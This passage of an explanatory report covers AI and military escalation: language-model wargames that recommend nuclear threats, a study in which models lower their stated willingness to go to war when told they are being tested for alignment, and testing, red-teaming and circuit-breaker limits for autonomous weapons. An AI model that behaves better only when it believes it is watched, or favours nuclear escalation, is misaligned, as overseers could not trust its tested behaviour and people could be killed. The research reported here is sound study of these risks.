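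Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not prove that a model is safe. Inconsistency also makes a rival's software harder to predict, because even a perfect copy of its model might choose differently next time.

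The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by at most eight percentage points. The researchers do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. No human experts answered the same questions, so the models can be compared with each other but not with people.

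### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who also use wargames to study nuclear escalation, criticise Payne's games in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models are evidence about language models and very little else. They are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been published about how to back down or accept a defeat, so the models have had less material on this to learn from.

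Payne mostly agrees about the scope, calling his scenarios deliberately artificial and writing that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But he hopes such games can help explore human crises, once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they do not.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game cause the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the AI models set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and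 the models used nuclear weapons.

This suggests that the models fight because somebody has told them to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to decide between the explanations. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the goal and the format of the moves, since his models chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only those two things.

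When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all types of scenario, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list, and only one of 40 included a nuclear element. A fixed list of options evidently leaves out some conditional and diplomatic answers, but probably too few to explain Payne's results.

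The wording of Payne's scenarios may matter more. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again" for the rising side, and models quoted it when explaining why they attacked. His published code includes a prompt saying that nuclear options needed careful thought but could be strategically important, and a reader of the code complained that this pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but Gemini was playing that leader in some of the passages he quotes and may have been following its instructions.

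The scenarios cannot be the whole explanation, though, because different models played the same one very differently. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Both the instructions and the model seem to matter, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

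### Models that know they are being tested

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

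That sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models and cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. Adding it made civilian deaths the largest influence on 12 of them, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

The experiment is large and simple, which makes the result convincing. But Chupilkin told the models they were being tested and did not check whether they would have detected this without being told. He cautions that the result does not prove deception.

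It is also unclear whether such awareness would make a wargame's results too mild or too alarming. A model may act more peacefully than it would in real use if it treats the exercise as a possible safety test, but it may choose a nuclear strike if it treats the exercise as a strategy game in which no one is harmed. Games can distort human behavior too. League and Dawson note that they make people more eager to act than they would be in reality.

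Many simulations also depend on a referee. In the games by Rivera and colleagues, a language model decided what each action led to. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent such referees are, using 378 scripted actions from nine games, none of them about combat. Each AI referee judged every action twice with the same dice rolls. Referees that set the odds freely reversed 14% to 16% of their own outcomes, compared with 3% to 6% for referees that adjusted a number from a rulebook. A study that runs each game once with a referee that sets the odds freely may therefore report a turning point that the same referee would have decided differently if it had judged the action again.

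### From leaders to weapons

Almost all of these studies put a person or a model in a leader's chair and let the sides take turns. They test a player's judgement in reading a rival, taking risks and deciding whether to accept a loss. The flash war argument is about how quickly simple rules on both sides can escalate by reacting to each other before anyone exercises judgement. A drone that classifies radar signals does not consider its reputation, and a language model that writes several paragraphs before each move takes longer than two seconds to react.

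The results apply more directly to planning software. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American programme that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames. A planner that tends to recommend threats could bring armed patrols closer together, or lead a commander to loosen the patrols' rules for opening fire. That would raise the loop gain before the first encounter, although people would have time to reject the advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* calls it unlikely that any government will let a model decide on a nuclear launch, and lists machine speed as a separate danger that could lead people into war.

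*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) examined the weapons more directly. It changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game so that American and opposing forces, each about the size of an infantry company, could use remotely operated or fully autonomous combat vehicles. The game was meant to test how the vehicles would perform in a battle that both sides had already chosen to fight, so it could not show whether the vehicles would have started one.

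None of the studies above simulates two rival sets of weapon software reacting to each other within seconds. An agent-based simulation, in which each boat or drone follows its own rules, could do this. Researchers would give each side rules for approaching, tracking and firing, add sensor errors, start with one false alarm and count the attacks that follow, which would let them measure the loop gain instead of assuming it. They could also use reinforcement learning to train opponents that adapt to each other.

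Such a simulation would need many runs, because only about 18% of exchanges with a gain of 1.1 keep growing in the simple model. To estimate that share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,400 runs.

With 21 runs, as in Payne's games, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, so the researchers could barely tell a rare problem from a common one. Playing 1,400 short clashes is easy for a computer but not feasible for human players.

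A military can load its own software into the simulation but has to guess the enemy's rules, which are harder to obtain than the computing power. It can try hundreds of guesses and see which combinations escalate out of control, as the rules of the two imagined sea patrols did. This would identify which of its own rules are dangerous against many possible opponents, even if it could not predict the outcome of an encounter with the real enemy.

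## What testing can and cannot reveal

A military that simulates hundreds of possible enemies still has to decide when it has tested a weapon enough to field it. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy partly answers that question. It requires realistic trials of hardware and software, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The trials must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". When the software changes, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

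The directive is vaguer about the standard for passing. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which allows some risk. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, although the number of trials needed depends mostly on that figure.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before development and again before fielding. Others are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vessels against objects rather than people. The southern boats in the imagined sea patrols might have qualified if an operator had been watching, because they fired on an uncrewed vessel to defend themselves. Patriot would probably qualify too, although it is the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of fratricide. The testing rules still apply to exempt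 weapons.

Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive also treats each weapon system separately. It does not explicitly require a trial in which two separately approved weapons meet, although testers could read "emergent behavior" as requiring one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a single weapon system. Just Security likewise expects autonomy to lie increasingly in networks of connected platforms. Defining weapon systems this way would make it easier to require tests of combinations.

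### Changing rules and a smaller test office

The current public text dates from January 2023. The White House memorandum of June 2026 required an update by 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI and called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Congress had already required a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

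The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees much of this testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic trials and approves test plans for the largest programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require.

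The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by a further two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. If both go ahead, far fewer people will have to do more checking.

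### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers run *n* realistic trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of *n* trials without a failure drops to 5%. It is about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of *p* takes about 3 ÷ *p* trials without a failure. The table shows this for three rates. The middle one is Patriot's rough rate of fratricide per friendly sortie in 2003, and the last is the rate at which fratricides would have made up only 1% of its engagements.

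| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 20,500 | 61,500 | 8.4 years |
| 1 in 450,000 | 1.35 million | 185 years |

A weapon with Patriot's error rate would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 95% of the time. Even the whole 2003 air campaign would have been too small a test to rule out that rate. If none of its 41,000 sorties had ended in fratricide, that result would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 13,700.

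Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached a similar result for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

The number of possible combinations makes testing harder still. Twenty kinds of system form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 61,500 trials per pair, testing just the pairs would require almost 12 million trials. If each system has two software versions in service and testers treat each version as a separate kind, there are 780 pairs. The Pentagon's second Gauntlet contest flew 23 drone models on 1,858 sorties. Those models form 253 pairs, so the same number of sorties would have allowed about seven meetings per pair.

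Testers can reduce the number of exercises by putting many systems into each one. If they divide 20 systems into four groups of five and bring two groups together at a time, six exercises cover every pair. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in several kinds of ordinary software and found that most required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. This gives some reason for optimism about testing in pairs. But two weapons in the same exercise may never meet at the distance or angle that causes a failure.

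Testers can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose a battery fails only when its data link is down, and then only once in 400 encounters. If the link is down in 2% of encounters, the overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 ordinary trials to rule out. With the link deliberately switched off, 1,200 trials are enough. This works only if somebody already suspects the data link.

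### Live trials and the Navy's drone boats

In a live trial, crews operate real weapons on a range, usually with simulated shots. The sensors, radios, weather and people are all real, so the trial can reveal faults that nobody thought to put into a model. It records a few dozen or a few hundred encounters, which is enough to find common faults. If a fault appears in 10% of encounters, 29 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

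The US Navy found several such faults in 2025. Reuters reported that August that a drone boat had stalled unexpectedly during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers pulled him out.

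A source told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen drone boats failed in another Navy test off California in May 2025. The boats reportedly rejected their instructions and idled as a precaution, which left them in the way of other vessels.

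A boat that stops when its software malfunctions looks safe when tested alone, but stopping is dangerous if another boat is approaching and does not recognise it as an obstacle. The collision was only partly an emergent failure, because the first boat had malfunctioned, but its stall would not have caused an accident without the second boat. The tests let the Navy discover the faults without a death and before any of the boats had to fight. However, these faults were probably common, and a handful of trials would be very unlikely to reveal one as rare as Patriot's.

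Testers can gather a much larger sample of friendly traffic by disconnecting an air-defence battery's launchers and recording every time it would have fired. If 200 aircraft flew past each day, the battery would track 61,500 in about ten months. But most would have working transponders and follow planned routes. Few would be jets returning from combat with broken equipment, which are most at risk.

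### Simulation

A simulation needs the weapons' software and models of their sensors, surroundings and opponents. With these, it can estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, and it largely removes the shortage of trials. A hundred computers running in real time can simulate 61,500 one-minute encounters in about ten hours. Ten thousand computers could simulate that many encounters for each of the 1,140 groups of three in about five days.

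A simulation cannot reveal a fault that its models leave out. Suppose the designers assume that an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and its data link each fail once in 100 flights, independently. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 simulated flights. If half of the real IFF failures come from a power fault that also disables the data link, both fail about once in 200 flights, or 50 times as often. Running the simulation a million more times would make the estimate of one in 10,000 more precise but bring it no closer to the real rate.

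Colijn and Podar argue that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is true, but live trials sometimes reveal problems that nobody was looking for, and militaries can then add those problems to their simulations.

### Automated search for failures

In most random simulation runs, nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

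1. A simulator starts an encounter between aircraft.
2. The search program controls the events that would normally be random, such as how each pilot manoeuvres.
3. It gives the run a higher score if the aircraft come closer together and if the events it chose are fairly probable.
4. It uses the scores to choose events for the next run, and repeats this thousands of times.

The method lists the most likely ways it found for two aircraft to have a near mid-air collision, passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found these events significantly more often than random simulation did, and the events it found were more likely to happen. It also worked for encounters among three or more aircraft. The result is relevant to autonomous weapons because collision avoidance also depends on how several systems react to each other.

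A search guided by a score can need far fewer runs than random simulation. If a failure requires five events in a row, each with a 10% chance, it occurs about once in 100,000 runs, and random simulation needs about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If the score improves after each correct event, the search can find the events one at a time, in about ten runs each, or about 50 in all. The search does no better than chance if the score doesn't change until the failure itself.

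Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured a reduction of this kind in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated cars to behave dangerously at critical moments, then tested a real automated vehicle among them on tracks. They could then estimate the vehicle's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary testing. A 1,000-fold speedup would cut 61,500 trials to about 62.

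The researchers could calculate a realistic crash rate because they had large records of how people normally drive. Weapon testers have no comparable record of how an enemy's weapons behave in a crisis. Their search can still find a dangerous sequence, such as a drifting boat followed by a radar contact, but its estimate of how likely that sequence is will be little more than a guess. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

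### Proving that a rule is safe

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible behaviour of a model. Engineers supply the weapon's exact rules, their assumptions about its surroundings and a property that must always hold. The result is either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it.

Suppose both sea patrols followed the rule "fire only after detecting an incoming shot". A short proof shows that neither side would start a fight, because the boat that fired first would have to have detected an earlier shot, which is impossible. With the southern boats' original rule, a checker would instead find a counterexample in which a boat drifts, another tracks it with radar, and the drifting boat fires.

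The proof assumes that no sensor ever reports a shot that did not happen. If each of 40 boats produces one such false report every 10,000 hours, the first will come after about 250 hours on average, or ten days of continuous patrol. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the real boats because they would not meet its assumption.

The number of cases to check grows quickly with the size of the swarm. If one drone can be in 50 states, ten drones have 50¹⁰ combinations, or almost 100 million billion. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked a rule for keeping robots together that had already run on real machines, but they had to limit the model to a few robots on a small grid. For some types of rule, the method Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) present in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of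 Robot Swarms* can prove that a property holds for any number of robots.

Software that learns from data is harder to check because it has no short list of rules. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small neural networks for a drone version of ACAS X, each with 300 artificial neurons. They proved that the networks had some of the required properties and found inputs that violated others. Verification tools have improved since, but a better tool cannot correct a false assumption about the sensors or the enemy.

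### Red teams

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a weapon fail. It needs access to the weapon and freedom to act in unexpected ways, and it produces examples of tricks that worked. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA trial of a robot meant to detect people. Engineers spent six days improving it with Marines' help. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

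Eight trials were enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot would catch fewer than a third of people using such tricks. Red teams are efficient because they look for failures that are common once an enemy knows how to cause them, even if they rarely happen by chance.

Testers can also use programs to play the enemy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. KataGo had learned by playing millions of games against itself, but this had not removed the weakness. Later research found that retraining KataGo against known attacks did not protect it from newly trained attackers.

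Testing a weapon mainly against copies of itself can miss weaknesses that an enemy could find. The program trained to beat KataGo, a Go-playing system, could play unlimited practice games against it, and an enemy that captures a working drone could practise against it in much the same way. Friendly red teams know their own weapon well but may not think of what a real enemy would try.

### Watching weapons in service

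A military can keep testing a weapon after fielding it by monitoring its use. Monitoring can reveal changes in the environment that no trial covered, but it needs logs from real operations and staff to read them. The Senate committee's draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than fratricides. If near misses occur on about 1 in 410 flights, 50 times as often as fratricides, a military has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 1,230 flights. The *Gettysburg*'s group had weeks of IFF faults and dropped data links to learn from before the cruiser fired on its own jets.

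The failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 shows that a known fault can still cause deaths if the correction arrives late. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) reports that a rounding error made the system's clock drift by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous operation, so the radar looked for an incoming missile in the wrong place. Army officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Israeli users reported the drift on 11 February, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

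The delay would matter just as much if an emergent failure made several batteries fire, instead of stopping one from firing as that fault did. A military also learns little from monitoring about its rivals, whose weapons it seldom encounters in peacetime.

### An opponent that keeps changing

Every test of opposing weapons needs a stand-in for the enemy's software. A captured drone can provide one, and the readable code from the Zaporizhzhia wreck might do so. But the enemy may have changed its software since the drone was captured, possibly in response to the weapon under test.

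Suppose each side updates its software once a week, on different days. Each combination of versions then lasts three and a half days on average, and there are about 104 combinations a year. Even with 2,000 encounters a week, there would be only about 1,000 per combination. If none of them went wrong, that would rule out failure rates above 1 in 333.

Most updates to an autonomous weapon change little, so older evidence still counts for something, and treating every update as a new weapon is too strict. But a small change can matter a great deal when the loop gain is near 1, the point above which an exchange that used to die out could grow instead. For example, an update that makes one side's boats respond 22% more often would raise the loop gain from 0.9 to about 1.1. Testers cannot tell which updates are harmless without knowing how close the gain already was to 1, and that depends partly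 on the enemy.

A military can still measure how its own weapons respond to enemy fire. If they fire 0.2 shots on average for every enemy shot, the exchange can grow only if the enemy fires more than five shots on average for each of theirs. Testers can use automated search to look for the enemy behaviour that provokes the strongest response, then check whether the average stays below 0.2. They don't need the enemy's software to do this, but the search may miss a provocation that the enemy later finds.

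### Field first or test first

The case for fielding counter-drone weapons quickly starts from the danger of having no defence against attacks such as the Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of guidance that aims to reform the lengthy approvals for such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A year of trials against last year's drones may also be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against this year's. The directive allows for learning in use, since it requires the officials who approve a weapon to confirm that the military can reprogram it quickly enough to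 correct unintended behaviour.

In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident with a hastily fielded weapon. The enemy's aim would be to get the country where it happened to restrict American bases or flights. Ordinary trials would not measure the risk of deliberate incidents, since they count accidents that happen by chance.

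Whether to delay a weapon for testing depends partly on how likely the tests are to find its faults. Suppose a new interceptor would save two lives a month and full testing would take six months, so 12 people would die during the delay. The interceptor may also have a hidden fault that would eventually kill 50 people. If testing would certainly find the fault, fielding the interceptor at once would save more lives on average as long as the chance of a fault is below 24%. If testing would find it only half the time, that threshold rises to 48%. Tests that cannot detect interaction faults are therefore a weak reason for delay, which is an argument for improving them.

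When the possible accident is larger, a much lower chance of a fault justifies delaying deployment to test. If a fault could start a war that killed 10,000 people, waiting six months for perfect testing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that fault exceeded 0.12%.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, wants faster adoption of AI but argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing, not eliminate it. He proposes more spending on red teams and test environments, and minimum requirements for how different systems work together. A former Army aviation officer, he expects soldiers to use AI weapons widely only if they trust them. On this view, a test office that is too small could slow adoption.

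Deploying weapons before testing them thoroughly is most defensible for cheap interceptors over a country's own territory in wartime. Their mistakes happen one at a time and mostly destroy other drones, and operators can learn from them. Near crewed aircraft, each mistake can kill, so the military should first test thoroughly how well the interceptors identify targets. Learning through deployment is least suitable for armed patrols alongside a rival's patrols in peacetime, because the first failure could start the fighting.

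## Circuit breakers and other limits built into weapons

Testing will miss some faults, so militaries also need ways to contain failures that nobody predicted. For decades, stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work even when nobody knows why prices are moving, which makes them attractive for weapons too.

### How markets stop themselves

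American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after share prices fell 22.6% in one day. The current market-wide rules measure how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

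The exchanges reached these thresholds by trial and error. The New York Stock Exchange describes the history in a rule filing, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The breaker first stopped trading in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5%. Prices kept falling when trading resumed and reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9%.

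A second mechanism, limit up-limit down, covers individual shares. Under the LULD Plan, nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. For most smaller companies it is 10%. If sellers' best price drops to the lower edge, or buyers' best price rises to the upper edge, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel those orders, so a stray order can clear without stopping trading. If the orders remain after that, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.

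### Whether halts help

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied 500 large companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2014 and 2021 and found that pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders used the pauses, which typically lasted about three minutes, to place orders in the opposite direction to the price move. Because pauses follow sharp price moves, a simple comparison with shares that did not pause would make them look harmful. The researchers instead relied on the fact that the exchange sets its triggers in yen, so one share can need a larger percentage move than another to trigger a pause solely because of its price level.

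The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, particularly when the whole market was falling. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found higher volatility after pauses, but it compared periods before and after the rule began, and other things had also changed between them. The Tokyo result is more convincing, although the exchange's owner supplied the data and published the paper.

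On 24 August 2015, the American market-wide circuit breaker failed to trip, although the other safeguard tripped constantly. Prices plunged at the opening, but many shares on the New York Stock Exchange started trading late, and the S&P 500 index used the previous Friday's prices for them. According to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index fell 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The index therefore never reached the breaker's 7% threshold.

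Meanwhile the limits on individual securities caused 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). About 60% of the halts came as prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, 2015), so many of them interrupted the recovery. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds and found that 50 paused more than four times each and one paused 11 times.

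ICI, the fund industry's association, blamed the way trading restarted after halts. Its paper *Traders, Start Your Engines* counts more than 1,300 halts, some within a minute of trading starting or resuming. The exchanges shared a rule for stopping trading but had different rules for setting the first price afterwards and for handling waiting orders.

The market-wide breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March it tripped one second after the opening. The exchanges' working group concluded that the halts calmed trading, since price swings subsided after the restarts and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose in the first moments, but that buyers returned to the hardest-hit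 shares.

Stopping every market at once was difficult. The Chicago futures exchange learned on a conference call each time a circuit breaker tripped, then halted its contracts by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during these delays over the four days. Two patrols with a two-second response cycle could go through 30 cycles in a minute.

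South Korea has used circuit breakers the most lately. On 6 November 2026 the KOSPI share index fell more than 8% within minutes of the opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, its tenth such halt of the year (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). A milder measure called the sidecar suspends only program trading, so it does little when people also want to sell. It had tripped 43 times on the KOSPI by late July. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports doubts about its value, because shares often kept falling until the full breaker tripped.

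### Rushing to act before a halt

A threshold can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a model in which prices become more volatile as the market approaches the threshold, and the chance of tripping it rises increasingly fast.

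China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the first day, the fall reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later the market crossed both thresholds again, the session ended after half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule.

The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries and found that price moves accelerated before the threshold. But trading volume fell in most cases, which looks more like buyers stepping back than sellers rushing in. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that American traders traded less aggressively just before the halts. The US index fell further after every restart but never reached the next threshold of 13%, though it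 came close on 16 March, at 12.18%. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rule, but the gap between the US thresholds of 7% and 13% may well have helped, since China's were only two points apart.

The risk that a circuit breaker will make both sides rush to fire before it trips depends on whose shots it counts. If it stops both sides after a combined total of ten shots, each side has a reason to fire most of the ten itself. If each side has a separate allowance, it has a reason to save its shots, because each one it fires leaves it with fewer.

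### What a military circuit breaker needs

Any circuit breaker needs a quantity to measure, a threshold that trips it, a response and someone to restart activity. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an "escalation metric" that combines the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, but reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

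Such a metric would probably react too slowly in a short clash. The two imagined sea patrols fight for only a minute, on one front and with no new kinds of weapon. A count of each side's own engagements is cruder, but a boat can keep it without a radio link or any knowledge of the enemy. A breaker that relied on reports to headquarters could fail as the S&P 500 index did in 2015, by measuring a situation that had already changed.

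The threshold is hard to set because a breaker cannot distinguish a runaway exchange from a real attack. Suppose a patrol has a legitimate reason to fire about once a month. If these occasions were independent, two would fall in the same hour about once in 118 years, so a limit of one engagement per hour would almost never trip by coincidence. But a real attack also produces several engagements at once, so the limit would trip when the patrol most needs to fire.

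*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured this trade-off for AI traders by simulating a market with 400 agents. It tested a limit that stopped each agent from trading after it lost 3% of a full position. This limit alone kept the agents from deepening two price shocks. When a share's true value fell 8%, agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the limit and a separate fast halt, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

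The fast halt also tripped when nothing was wrong. With a trigger of three standard deviations, it stopped agents running on the DeepSeek model 0.6 times in a calm hour and agents running on Gemini 2.4 times. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced the DeepSeek rate to 0.2. Because the rate of false halts can differ this much between models, a military might have to reset its thresholds whenever it updates its weapons' software.

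A circuit breaker should cause as little disruption as possible when it trips. The limits in the simulation made an agent stop trading but did not force it to sell its holdings, because a forced sale would have moved the price again. Similarly, an armed boat should stop shooting but keep its engines, sensors and radio running. A sudden turn could provoke the other side, and a dead stop could cause a collision, as in the Navy's trials off California.

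Restarting a weapon needs as much care as stopping it. Scharre recounts that after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Just over a week later, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the operator switched it to ready. Because the battery was still in auto-fire mode, it fired at once and killed Nathan White in his F/A-18. Scharre writes that the track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and that the operator either did not know about the auto-fire mode or had forgotten it. A weapon that restarts in its most restrictive mode would prevent this kind of failure.

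### Six limits and their costs

A cap on the number of engagements per hour limits how much damage a weapon can do before anyone understands what is wrong. The American M16A2 rifle, from the 1980s, has a simple cap of three rounds per pull of the trigger, because soldiers had wasted ammunition on fully automatic fire. The Army later returned to fully automatic fire with the M4A1 carbine, so even a modest cap can lose favour with its users. For an autonomous weapon, a cap stops a runaway exchange or a long series of mistaken attacks. But it also limits defence, since a patrol capped at three engagements can stop at most three of 20 attackers.

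Geofences are software-enforced boundaries that keep weapons out of places where they could do the most harm. Torpedoes have long had a similar limit. In October 1944, the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 men. Later designs shut the torpedo down if it turns back towards the submarine that fired it.

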